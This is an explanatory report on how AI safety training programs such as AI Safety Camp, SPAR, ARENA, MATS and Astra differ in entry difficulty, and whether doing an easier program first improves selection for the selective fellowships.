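# Using AI Safety Camp and SPAR as steps toward MATS, ARENA or Astra

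## What are these programs, and how hard is each to enter?

AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical work, such as testing models for dangerous behavior or finding out what goes on inside them, and policy work, such as working out what rules AI companies should have to follow. Many people enter the field through short programs run by nonprofits. Newcomers are often advised to finish a project in a part-time program that accepts a fairly large share of applicants before applying to a paid fellowship that accepts few.

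AI Safety Camp (AISC) and SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) are part-time and easier to enter. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) and Astra are selective fellowships that pay people to do research full-time. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a five-week engineering course and doesn't fit well in either group.

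The table describes a 2026 round of each program. The details come from AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, SPAR's call for Spring 2026 applicants, ARENA's report on its eighth run, MATS's *Autumn 2026* and its announcement of pay for that round, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

| Program | Organizer | 2026 round | Time per week | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC | AI Safety Camp | January to April | 10 hours | Online | None guaranteed |
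| SPAR | Kairos | February 16 to May 16 | 5–20 hours | Online | None |
| ARENA | ARENA | May 25 to June 26 | Full-time | London | Housing; no stipend listed |
| MATS | MATS Research | September 28 to December 4 | 40 hours | Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Astra | Constellation | September 2026 to February 2027 | Full-time | Berkeley, with a smaller base in London | $8,400 a month |

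### Part-time research at AISC and SPAR

In every program here except ARENA, participants work on a research project under a mentor, the researcher who proposes or supervises the project and often chooses who joins it. AI Safety Camp (AISC) calls this person the project lead. It asks leads of research projects to have some research experience. A year of a PhD or a completed program such as MATS or an earlier AISC is enough, so a lead may have only slightly more experience than the team. Leads work on the project at least ten hours a week, read the applications for it and choose the team members.

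AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition had 27 varied public projects, including a simulation of markets in permits for computing power, a search for recurring reasoning circuits inside language models, and a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI. One organizer oversees the research projects and another oversees the campaigns to stop or pause AI development. Someone who wants to finish with a technical paper has to choose a project carefully.

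Whether AI Safety Camp pays stipends depends on its funding. In its fundraising for this edition, it set stipends at $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member for the whole program, if donors covered them. When project leads applied, the organizers had no stipend funds and expected that any later grant would reach only participants in low-income countries. They then sought matched donations partly for that purpose.

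SPAR, run by Kairos, an organization that works on bringing people into AI safety, is much larger than AISC, the other part-time program. Its Spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, about 58 of them in alignment, model evaluation and control, and about 45 in policy and governance. Its mentors also tend to be more senior than AISC's leads. In *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, SPAR asks for mentors with research experience at the level of a late PhD student or someone who has completed MATS, so MATS alumni can end up supervising people who hope to get into MATS. Mentors give two to ten hours a week, write their own application questions and may accept any number of applicants, including none. A project can apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing, but the participants are volunteers.

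SPAR requires no prior research experience. The program lasts three months and ends with an online Demo Day, where, according to SPAR's *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI*, participants present to researchers from organizations that include MATS and Constellation. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for recruiting SPAR mentors, required a midterm and a final report so that mentors and participants would both have "legible outputs". These are work that a stranger can inspect and judge, such as a paper, a public code repository, a replication of someone else's result or a research post. According to the organizers, most SPAR projects lead to a paper or preprint with participants among the authors.

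### ARENA's engineering course

ARENA is a taught course in which all participants follow the same curriculum. They have a lecture in the morning and work in pairs on exercises whose answers the teachers already know. The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. In the second week, participants build a small language model and replicate results from well-known papers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the fourth covers evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can do or tends to do. Participants work on a project of their own only in the last week.

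In a research program, by contrast, participants spend ten weeks to five months on one unanswered question, and may find that the idea fails. They learn engineering as the project requires it. ARENA graduates can build and test the kind of system that safety researchers study, but they have at most a week's project to show for it. SPAR participants may have a paper and still have gaps in their engineering, so the two programs are hard to rank. People in ARENA's 2026 intake also took the course at quite different stages. Of the 26 who finished, eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, including some who had just left another fellowship. Twelve held a doctorate or were working toward one.

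ARENA's staff choose the participants. They look for Python skill and for signs that a person will go into safety work rather than general AI development. In 2026 they used a written application, a coding test and an interview, and the process took about seven weeks from opening to decision. The curriculum is open to anyone, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests it to technical applicants as preparation. Applicants whom ARENA rejects can still study it, but without the teachers, a partner or fixed hours.

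### The paid fellowships

MATS places fellows with mentors from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from smaller research groups. People apply to a stream, which is either one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research area. Selection criteria vary by stream. For its stream, the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, looks for a strong mathematical background. Applicants to the Anthropic stream submit one application for all its mentors. The mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows try these out for about a week before stating their preferences. All MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and have $8,000 a month to spend on computing. Afterwards they can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

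Applicants first choose tracks, which are broad areas such as theory or policy, and those who advance choose streams within them. Depending on the stream, they may face a coding test, an interview or a work test (a short sample of the job). Each stream then ranks the applicants it wants. Neither MATS nor Astra requires experience in AI safety. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an Autumn 2026 fellow in the OpenAI stream reports having had no machine-learning experience to list.

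Astra is a five-month fellowship run by Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. It lasts about twice as long as the main MATS program and has a larger computing budget, up to $15,000 a month. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists two streams, which are closer to what MATS calls tracks: machine-learning research, and strategy and governance. Constellation announced more than 25 mentors for the strategy and governance stream in the round that began in September 2026. Applicants to the machine-learning stream go through an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, work tests and an interview.

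In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, one applicant, yeedrag (2025), reports spending 9 hours applying to SPAR, 22 to MATS and 17.5 to Astra, which accepted the same coding score and references as MATS. Five of the Astra hours went to a timed exercise in which the applicant received a research topic and had to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a half-hour presentation. SPAR asked for essays on particular projects and two short interviews. The applicant already had a first-author conference paper and a summer of red-teaming research (trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses), and won places at SPAR and Astra but not at MATS.

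### Acceptance rates

MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7% of applicants. The range may partly reflect two ways of counting. In Summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first form and about 7% of those who completed every stage. For Summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports offers for 5.7% of applications.

MATS was once far easier to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications. MATS described Summer 2026, with 120 fellows, as its largest round yet, so the 2022 round had fewer places than that and can hardly have drawn more than about 360 applicants. Summer 2026 drew 2,203. Advice from people who joined in the early rounds therefore describes much weaker competition than applicants face now.

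ARENA is about as selective as MATS. It received 571 applications for its 2026 run, up from around 370 for the previous one. The summary of its report lists 30 offers, but a later passage lists 35 people selected, eight of whom could not attend, so the acceptance rate was either 5% or 6%. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places ARENA on the same level as SPAR and AISC, one below MATS and Astra. That ranking may be fair as a judgment of how much research experience each program expects, but it is misleading as a guide to the chance of getting in. ARENA's staff call the course "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

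Constellation does not publish an acceptance rate for Astra. The four-stage selection process and the pay suggest that the rate is closer to MATS's than to SPAR's, but this is a guess.

SPAR's figures are the most detailed. For Fall 2025, a round with more than 80 projects, the organizers broke down the share of people who got into at least one project by how many they had applied to:

- 1–2 projects: 13%
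- 3–5 projects: 20%
- 6–10 projects: 33%

Some of this rise probably comes from sending more applications, since each mentor judges separately. As a rough estimate, suppose that everyone in the lowest group applied to two projects and that each application had the same independent chance of success. The group's 13% success rate then implies a little under 7% per application. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 24% with four applications and 43% with eight, somewhat more than SPAR reports. Extra attempts alone could therefore account for a rise of this size.

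But the three groups contain different people. People who send eight applications may be more determined or have skills that suit more projects, which would raise their rate however many they sent. They may also be less choosy and write weaker answers, which would lower it. SPAR's averages cannot separate these effects, so they don't show that sending more applications would raise a person's chances from 13% to 33%.

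The odds of getting into SPAR also depend on the project. The most popular project that season drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. A mentor with 249 applicants and a handful of places rejects a larger share than MATS does. The organizers now put a badge on projects with few applications, though they warn that those places can fill quickly once people notice the badge.

SPAR's bar is lower only in relative terms. Its overall acceptance rate for the Fall 2025 round was about 18%, according to an unofficial figure from yeedrag, and even in the most successful group, two out of three applicants were rejected. Applicants can also be rejected by mistake. Every project initially rejected yeedrag because the two mentors who had held interviews misunderstood how the selection worked. Kairos corrected the error after the mentors wrote to ask what had happened.

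SPAR's 18% acceptance rate is hard to compare with MATS's 4–7% because the rates depend on who applies. The first MATS form takes an hour or two, which probably attracts people who wouldn't write several project essays for SPAR, and that lowers MATS's rate without making the program harder to enter. But MATS probably also draws more applicants who have already done research, in which case the real gap in difficulty is wider than the percentages suggest.

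AISC gives no acceptance rate for the people who joined its teams in 2026, but the organizers accepted 19 of 31 research proposals from would-be project leads. About 220 people applied to join teams for the 2024 edition, which had about 150 participants, probably including some 30 project leads. On those numbers, more than half of the applicants got in, which would make AISC by far the easiest of the five programs to enter, unless applications have grown since then as they have at MATS and ARENA.

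## What do organizers and applicants advise, and why?

People who hope to get into MATS often plan to write a research paper on their own first. A facilitator of the technical course at BlueDot, which runs online introductions to AI safety, has met many of them and thinks they should join SPAR or a similar program instead. The facilitator makes the fullest case for this advice in a post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. The post is mostly about engineers and scientists from other fields who want a first paper at a machine-learning conference. Some plan to write one before they apply anywhere, and others decide to after MATS rejects them.

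### The case against a solo first paper

A first project needs a question that other researchers care about and that a newcomer has a decent chance of answering. The facilitator argues that few newcomers can identify such a question, but an experienced mentor can.

Feedback also comes much faster in a program. Participants meet their mentor at least once a week and talk to teammates daily, and the mentor or a teammate may notice that an idea is already in the literature or can't work. Someone working alone may not learn this until months later, when a friend or conference reviewer reads the draft.

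A paper can also require more skills than a newcomer has, including engineering, theory, experimental design and academic writing. Teammates can supply skills the others lack, and a mentor can teach judgment that is hard to learn from reading, such as which experiment to run next and how to interpret the result. People are also less likely to give up on a stalled project if they have promised their team something by next week's call.

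The facilitator estimates that a typical paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, takes about six months of full-time work for one person. This assumes four authors working for about four months, with a senior scientist giving 2–5 hours a week and the other three giving 15–20 hours each. Those hours add up to roughly 810 to 1,130, or 4.7 to 6.5 months at 40 hours a week, so six months is toward the high end but reasonable. By comparison, someone who spends 15 hours a week on a program for three to five months puts in about 200 to 325 hours.

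This estimate probably understates how long a solo author would take, because it assumes that a newcomer works as fast as the senior scientist. But a solo author has no team to coordinate and could aim for something smaller than a NeurIPS paper.

The facilitator also points out that papers with one or two authors were very rare at NeurIPS 2025 and that most had four or more. This is less convincing than the arguments about choosing a problem and getting feedback. Most machine-learning researchers have colleagues to write with, so few try to publish alone, and the list of accepted papers doesn't include the attempts that failed.

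But those are arguments for having a mentor and teammates, and a program is only one way to find them. In *The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline*, an independent researcher agrees that newcomers shouldn't work alone, but recommends finding a collaborator at the same level rather than waiting for a fellowship. The facilitator thinks writing directly to a senior scientist is usually worse than joining a program, because the scientist might give one to three hours a week and the newcomer would still have no teammates or clear deadline. A SPAR participant whose mentor gives only two hours a week and accepts nobody else may be in much the same position.

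The facilitator does recommend some solo work for newcomers, such as studying ARENA's material, replicating papers and publishing the code on GitHub. They can also do research projects of up to two weeks, alone or at an event such as a three-day hackathon or BlueDot's 30-hour project sprint. The drawbacks of working alone appear once a project lasts more than about a month.

Some people who get into their first program consider turning it down to study alone until they feel ready. The facilitator tells them to accept, because the organizers have already judged them good enough.

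### What a program may supply

The facilitator's argument is mostly about finishing a paper. A later application might also benefit from the skills the applicant learned, a mentor who can give a reference, and evidence that the applicant suits the work. A program can provide some of these without the others.

ARENA asked its 2026 participants to rate their own competence before and after the course. Their average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. They also estimated how long each of the four taught weeks would have taken them to learn alone, and ARENA reports that these estimates add up to about 9.6 weeks, more than twice the length of the teaching. For the evaluations week, they estimated only 1.3 weeks. One participant thought the course wasn't that much faster than studying alone, but that it "provided the structure and motivation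 for it to actually happen". These are guesses by people who had just finished a course they enjoyed, but they suggest that a disciplined person could learn much of the engineering without getting a place.

A finished piece of work is harder to produce alone, for the reasons the facilitator gives. SPAR tells applicants that its participants and mentors produce "concrete work that serves as a strong signal for future opportunities". Selective fellowships ask for more evidence of past work in some fields than in others. Constellation highly recommends writing samples in its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* but makes them optional for the machine-learning stream.

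When a paper has four authors, a selector can't tell from the paper alone what the applicant contributed, but a mentor who supervised the work can explain it. MATS sends referees a form with specific questions instead of asking for a letter, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, so a referee needs to have seen enough of the applicant's work to answer them. Constellation asks for at least two referees for Astra and encourages applicants to include someone from its network. SPAR's mentors include people from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and MATS, some of whom are probably in that network. A reference from one of AISC's less experienced project leads probably counts for less.

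A program also lets people find out whether they like the work. ARENA participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. One planned to work in a neighboring field instead. ARENA's staff consider a loss of confidence equally useful, since it can keep someone out of the wrong career.

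AISC lets people who can't leave a job try safety research on the side. Linda Linsefors, one of its organizers, wrote in the comments on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that academics and software engineers join for this reason. Another commenter, a former participant, thought the main benefit had been encouragement to see oneself as someone who could do this work. Selectors wouldn't see that encouragement in an application to a later program, but it may determine whether a person applies at all.

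### What the programs tell applicants

MATS suggests gaining research experience through a program such as SPAR or PIBBSS, a master's degree or PhD in AI safety with a strong supervisor, or self-directed projects. For technical skills, it suggests a course such as ARENA. It also advises applicants to publish blog posts and share their findings, both to build a track record and to find people who can recommend them. MATS doesn't rank these options or require any of them. It is more open to self-directed research than the BlueDot facilitator, although it doesn't say how long such a project should be.

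SPAR gives similar advice to its own applicants. It recommends that technical applicants study ARENA's curriculum and do some independent research, starting with replicating a paper. It advises policy applicants to collect writing samples, for example by writing a class paper on AI policy or starting a blog.

SPAR advises doing ARENA before SPAR, and MATS advises doing it before MATS. ARENA advertises that some of its alumni have gone on to MATS. But SPAR recommends only ARENA's free curriculum. The London course is a goal in its own right, and some people take it after a research fellowship. A person could sensibly study the curriculum, do a SPAR project, take the London course and then apply to MATS.

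The 2026 forum post on how to reject fellowship applicants contains a "readiness grid" for choosing among programs. Its author had heard colleagues describe a ladder of fellowships and thought it lacked a dimension for the type of work. The grid therefore has columns for technical research, policy, and general roles such as operations and communications. Its rows are four stages:

- Stage 0, things anyone can start this week, such as a hackathon or ARENA's materials
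- Stage 1, introductory courses such as BlueDot's
- Stage 2, a first research project with a mentor, including SPAR, AISC and ARENA
- Stage 3, competitive and usually full-time fellowships, including MATS and Astra

The author filled in the grid with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and admits that the placements are partly guesswork. MATS is in Stage 3 for technical research, but its policy track is in Stage 2. PIBBSS, which MATS recommends as preparation, is next to MATS in Stage 3.

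A commenter objected in particular to Stage 2, which groups SPAR and AISC with ERA, a paid, in-person fellowship with a demanding selection process. The commenter would divide programs into unpaid part-time ones, competitive full-time fellowships, and a still more elite group. This division makes more sense for someone estimating their chances or deciding whether to quit a job. However, it has no obvious place for ARENA, which is full-time and competitive but pays no stipend.

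MATS can also be a step toward Astra. In its announcement of Astra's strategy and governance stream, Constellation names MATS alumni among the junior people it wants. It also wants mid-career professionals who already know the field, for instance through ERA or the Pivotal fellowship. Constellation tells Astra applicants in general that they need no prior experience in AI safety, but applicants to this stream should have "prior engagement with AI safety". They therefore have more reason to do another program first than people applying to do machine-learning research.

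Organizers have argued about whether the programs form a sequence. In January 2024, in the comments on the Arb Research assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS described a pipeline toward technical AI safety research. He noted that some AISC participants had later done MATS, and said that MATS highly recommended taking an introductory course before applying. Sam Holton, who worked on the assessment, called MATS a "next step" after AISC for many people. Linsefors rejected this view, writing that people's careers don't run in a straight line and that AISC takes people at every stage. She gave the example of a research lead who had joined someone else's project the next year, which she saw as lending expertise, not as a move backward.

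One person in that discussion had gone from AISC to MATS. He left his job, spent four months learning and working on his AISC project, attended two rounds of MATS, and then became an independent researcher. His path looks like the pipeline Kidd described, except that he took the introductory course during AISC instead of before it. He also joined MATS in its early days, when it was much easier to get into.

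### What rejected applicants hear

The person who made the readiness grid also collected rejection letters that they and their colleagues had received from about 20 organizations, and had Claude look for common features. Nearly every organization told people to apply again. Almost half recommended BlueDot, the organization named most often, and many suggested 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The letters also often suggested working in public by posting research, writing essays or putting code on GitHub.

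Advice to take BlueDot's courses can be useful to a beginner. The author writes that for someone who has already taken them, hearing it repeatedly is frustrating and can make a person feel stuck at the beginning. A commenter with experience of large hiring rounds similarly wrote that people who reach a late round are probably well past introductory courses. Both are giving their impressions, and nobody has surveyed rejected applicants about it.

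Part of the trouble is that many organizations send every rejected applicant the same letter. An applicant who narrowly missed a place can't tell that from the letter, and may go back to basics when another application would make more sense. Some organizations do better. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one of the author's colleagues, who reached the third stage, received long comments on a work test, much of them written by a language model. Constellation described what had made past applicants stand out. ML4Good, which runs short technical courses, has seven versions of its letter.

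The advice to reapply is reasonable, at least at SPAR, where different mentors take part each round. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and the people accepted can be small, and that many of them just need another try. Some do need to learn more first, but an applicant can't tell from SPAR's general advice which group they are in.

### Three applicants' experiences

The applicant whom SPAR first rejected by mistake spent about 60 hours on seven applications in 2025. SPAR, Astra and ERA offered places. MARS, an unpaid program much like SPAR, rejected the applicant, and so did MATS, despite a perfect score on the MATS coding test. The applicant withdrew from a sixth program's selection process after accepting Astra's offer and was still waiting to hear from the seventh.

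SPAR can't have helped much with the Astra application, even though SPAR followed by Astra looks like the recommended sequence. Applications for that round of Astra closed on September 26, before a three-month fall project could have ended, and the applicant's two referees were a professor and a manager from a summer internship. The results also don't fit well with the idea that unpaid programs are a step toward paid ones, since two paid fellowships accepted someone an unpaid program had rejected.

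The Autumn 2026 MATS fellow with no machine-learning experience to list hadn't worked in AI safety either. The fellow had written a paper on automated planning, a branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, and had co-written two mathematics papers, one with a well-known mathematician. When applying, the fellow was also a software engineering intern at a large technology company. Eight of the nine MATS streams the fellow listed, Astra, and OpenAI's safety fellowship all rejected the fellow. The fellow scored only 435 out of 600 on a MATS coding test. OpenAI did offer an interview, which the fellow believes was mainly due to a detailed research proposal in the written application.

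People can evidently enter MATS without doing a safety program first. But this fellow already had papers that a stranger could read, and they may have mattered more than the proposal. An applicant with neither papers nor a research referee would have a much weaker application. This account also comes from someone who got in, and people with similar records who didn't are less likely to write about it.

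A third applicant, who had failed to get into earlier rounds of MATS, received twelve interviews and five offers in one round in 2024. The applicant concluded that a lack of exciting safety research had hurt the earlier applications more than applying to too few mentors. In interviews, mentors seemed most interested in the applicant's work on WMDP, a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, and on testing models' autonomy at METR, which evaluates AI systems. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or survey paper on AI deception. Written answers seemed to matter less than the applicant had expected, and one offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant hadn't answered.

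This is the best support in the three accounts for getting research experience before applying, especially experience close to a mentor's work. But it is the applicant's guess about what the mentors wanted. MATS had changed its application process for that round and offered its widest choice of mentors so far, which could have helped the applicant get in even with an unchanged record. Evaluations work at METR is also a much stronger credential than a part-time SPAR or AISC project, so a SPAR paper might not have drawn the same interest.

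## Does an earlier program make selection more likely?

Nobody has measured how much an earlier program raises a person's chance of getting into MATS or Astra. There are figures on how many MATS fellows took this route and on which applicants MATS's mentors tend to want, but they don't show whether the same people would have got in without the earlier program. Almost nothing is public about Astra's applicants.

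### How many MATS fellows did another program first

Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had done one of nine fellowships that, in Clay's view, could lead directly to a job. The nine include MATS but not Astra. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports that 80 of the 647 (12.4%) had done another AI safety fellowship first. For MATS, it was 33 of 218 (15.1%). Clay found this surprisingly low and concluded that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual sequence of programs.

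The post is probably from late 2025 or early 2026. A later audit of training programs dates it to January 2024, but a comment under the post cites 446 MATS alumni, which seems too many for that date.

Clay also counted people who had gone directly between two programs, in either order. There were 13 links between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AISC, and 7 between MATS and ARENA. Only 15 of the 218 had done any fellowship after MATS, so if that count covers these three programs, at least 14 of the 29 links went from SPAR, AISC or ARENA to MATS. That puts the share who came to MATS directly from one of the three at between 6% and 13%.

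The real share is probably higher. Clay estimates that only a third to a half of alumni mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and thinks they are much less likely to list a junior program than a prestigious one. SPAR has also grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, which means many of these MATS alumni applied when few people had done SPAR. But even if half of the MATS fellows with an earlier program left it off their profiles, only about 30% of fellows would have done one, and most would still have got in without it.

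None of this gives a success rate for SPAR participants who apply to MATS, because a dataset of fellows leaves out the people MATS rejected. Thirteen acceptances would be an excellent record if 50 had applied, but worse than the average for all MATS applicants if 500 had. Even an excellent record might only mean that SPAR's mentors choose people MATS would have accepted anyway.

### What MATS's records show

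A set of analyses by MATS (2026), dated May 10, uses MATS's own records, including those of rejected applicants, to study how the program chose its Summer 2026 fellows. The analyses are unsigned and include no statement that MATS has approved the findings. The author probably worked on MATS's admissions, because the analyses use application scores and mentor evaluations that outsiders wouldn't have, and they make recommendations for the next round. They read like internal working papers and contain a few inconsistencies.

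Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model and 804 reached Stage 3, where the streams review applicants themselves. The streams ranked 189 people, meaning at least one stream put each of them on its list. According to MATS, 126 of them received offers and 63 went on the waitlist. The analyses mostly measure success by whether a stream ranked the applicant.

The largest cut before Stage 3 depended on a score that language models gave each application. In the empirical track, which was by far the largest, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The research part also depended on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. Directly related experience got full credit, neighboring fields got 85% and distant ones 60%.

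An earlier program could plausibly help by giving an applicant more relevant experience. A physicist with good papers might lose 40% of the research score for working in a distant field, and a SPAR project on the right topic might recover some of it, even without making the physicist a better researcher. But the analyses don't test this, and one part-time project may not be enough to change how the model classifies someone's experience.

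#### Number of kinds of engagement

MATS asked applicants to tick the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as research programs and structured courses. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether applicants who ticked more boxes were more likely to be ranked. It reports the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant ticked more boxes than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counted as half. A predictor no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

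The count scored 0.525 (95% confidence interval 0.501 to 0.547), barely better than chance. This result hardly tests the advice to do a program first, because a person who had done both SPAR and AISC would have ticked "research program" once, the same as someone who had done a single weak program. The form also asked which programs people had done, but a bug swapped the follow-up questions for research programs and courses, so the program names are unreliable for anyone who hadn't ticked both.

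The comparison is also confounded because the groups differ in other ways that affect their chances of selection. People with strong research records may not need introductory programs, while those with weaker records may do several to catch up. A program could then help everyone who took it and still show almost no relationship with ranking.

Two other measures were somewhat better predictors. The length of time applicants had been involved in AI safety had an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 who gave a usable answer. MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their order matched a reference answer. That score had an AUC of 0.646. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth on this question and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A person could learn the expected order in a program, but also by reading.

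The analysis suggests replacing the tick boxes with a question about what applicants built, published or contributed. If MATS does this, an unfinished project will count for less on the form than it does now.

#### A referee from AI safety

The comparison most favorable to earlier programs is about references. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had at least one referee from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants.

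Part of that gap reflects which applicants supplied references. MATS collects them at Stage 2, so the 7.2% group includes 412 people with no categorized referee, many of whom had dropped out of the process early. Streams ranked only three of the 412. Excluding all 412 raises the comparison figure to 8.9% (137 of 1,541), still less than half of 19.6%.

The larger problem is that the experience that gets someone such a referee may itself help them get selected. Some of the 250 probably had a supervisor from a safety job or an earlier full-time fellowship, and that experience would have impressed the streams whoever wrote the reference. SPAR and AISC can also provide such a referee, but the data don't show how many of the 250 got theirs that way. MATS might also count a SPAR mentor at a university under "academia". Among Stage 3 applicants in the empirical track, having an AI safety referee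 had an AUC of only 0.568.

A reference may still matter in itself, since reviewers read it at Stage 3. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 of the 123 respondents named a mentor's reference as one of the ways MATS had helped them, and 30 named a stronger résumé. Alumni chose whether to take part. The survey covers MATS's effect on later careers, so it is only weak evidence of what a SPAR mentor's reference might do.

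#### Returning applicants

People who had applied to MATS before did much better than first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. Among Stage 3 applicants in the empirical track, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers.

The analysis concludes that the gap "narrows substantially" at Stage 3 and that streams don't see the two groups very differently. The gap narrows only as a ratio, which falls from about 2.4 to 1.8. In percentage points, it grows from 9 to 11. The two groups had almost the same average application score by then (2.51 and 2.44), so streams apparently valued something in returning applicants that the score didn't measure. The percentages may be a little too low, because this analysis counts 791 empirical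 applicants at Stage 3, while MATS's breakdown by track counts 638.

Returning applicants have had time to do a SPAR project, but also to publish a paper, start a PhD or change jobs, and MATS didn't analyze what they had done in between. They are also self-selected, since someone who reached the last stage is more likely to try again than someone who failed the first screen. Some may be former fellows, because the question was only whether they had applied before. The results give rejected applicants a good reason to apply again, but they don't show that SPAR is the best use of the time before the next application.

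### Where participants went afterwards

Another approach is to look at what happened to people after they did an easier program. Arb Research did this for AISC in its 2024 assessment, which AISC's organizers commissioned. Two of Arb's directors had taken part in AISC.

Arb looked up the publications of 101 people from three early online camps. Excluding work from their AISC projects, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. After setting aside those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Arb judged that 8 of the 101 had plausibly changed career direction after attending.

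Arb also ran a survey, in which 14 of 20 people said they had listed their AISC work on later applications. Two of the 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job, but selectors may not have cared about it in the other 12 cases. Arb had no comparison group and acknowledged that people who join AISC are already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field without it. It also studied jobs and publications, not admission to fellowships, and both AISC and the competition for places have changed a lot since those camps.

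ARENA's reports are much more recent but follow participants only until the last day of the course. Six of the 26 people who finished in June 2026 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of the course. In the previous round, which ended in February 2026, four of 29 participants were in hiring processes, and ARENA attributes one of these to the course. Most of the others in both rounds were applying for jobs or planning to. Neither report counts people who later entered MATS or Astra, and that would take at least several more months to find out.

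Kairos, which organizes SPAR, reports in a 2026 announcement of $50 million in new funding that it found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. It had an AI agent search for past participants, then checked each case by hand, and it considers the number conservative. The count covers all of Kairos's programs, including its support for university groups, and Kairos doesn't say how many participants it searched for. The count also doesn't show how many people did a selective fellowship between the program and the job.

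Kairos thinks a large share of these people owe their move mainly to its programs, partly because many had done no other AI safety program. If that is right, some people go straight from SPAR or another Kairos program into a job without needing MATS or Astra. That counts in SPAR's favor, but it doesn't show whether SPAR improves a MATS application.

### How a near-miss study could answer the question

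In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programs, including all five discussed here. None had published results for any comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own guesses.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, even if some of them would have been hired anyway. He pointed to a survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. When a commenter proposed choosing some fellows at random, he objected that mentors are volunteers who want the strongest applicants, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery at MATS, but they don't apply to the auditor's own proposal to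 compare past applicants who just got in with those who just missed.

The idea depends on the two groups being almost equally good, and there is some evidence that they would be. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive rounds, although the text gives a figure of under 25%, which is correct only for the first. The groups were small and included only accepted applicants, so applications may well be more informative across the whole pool. But selection near a cutoff depends on small differences between good applicants.

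#### Running it at SPAR

In a near-miss study of SPAR, researchers could compare the last person accepted on each project with the first person rejected, and check whether each was admitted to MATS or Astra within, say, 18 months. SPAR tells applicants that each mentor chooses separately, so there is no single cutoff. Mentors also review applications as they arrive, so a late applicant may be rejected because the places are already filled. Each mentor would therefore need to rank the finalists before making offers.

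The study should count everyone in both groups, including people who never apply to MATS or Astra. SPAR might work by encouraging people to apply, and results from applicants alone would not show that effect. Admission records from MATS and Constellation would also be better than LinkedIn searches, because people who did SPAR may be more likely to keep their profiles up to date.

Suppose that 5% of comparable people would get into MATS or Astra without SPAR and 10% would with it. These numbers are invented, but a doubling would be a large effect. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

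n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two admission rates. It gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 430. With one pair from each of the 130 projects in SPAR's Spring 2026 round, that would take three or four rounds. If SPAR raised the rate only from 5% to 7%, the study would need about 2,200 people in each group, which is probably impractical.

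Some people rejected from one project will get into another. The study should keep everyone in their original group and adjust for how many took part. Dropping the people who got into another project would make SPAR look more useful than it is, because they are likely to be among the best of the rejected group. If 90% of those accepted do SPAR and 20% of the near misses join another project, then under the invented rates above, 9.5% of the first group and 6% of the second would later get into a selective fellowship. Dividing this 3.5-point gap by the 70-point difference in participation recovers the true effect of 5 points. However, the smaller gap is harder to detect, which would raise the number of people needed to about 900 in each group.

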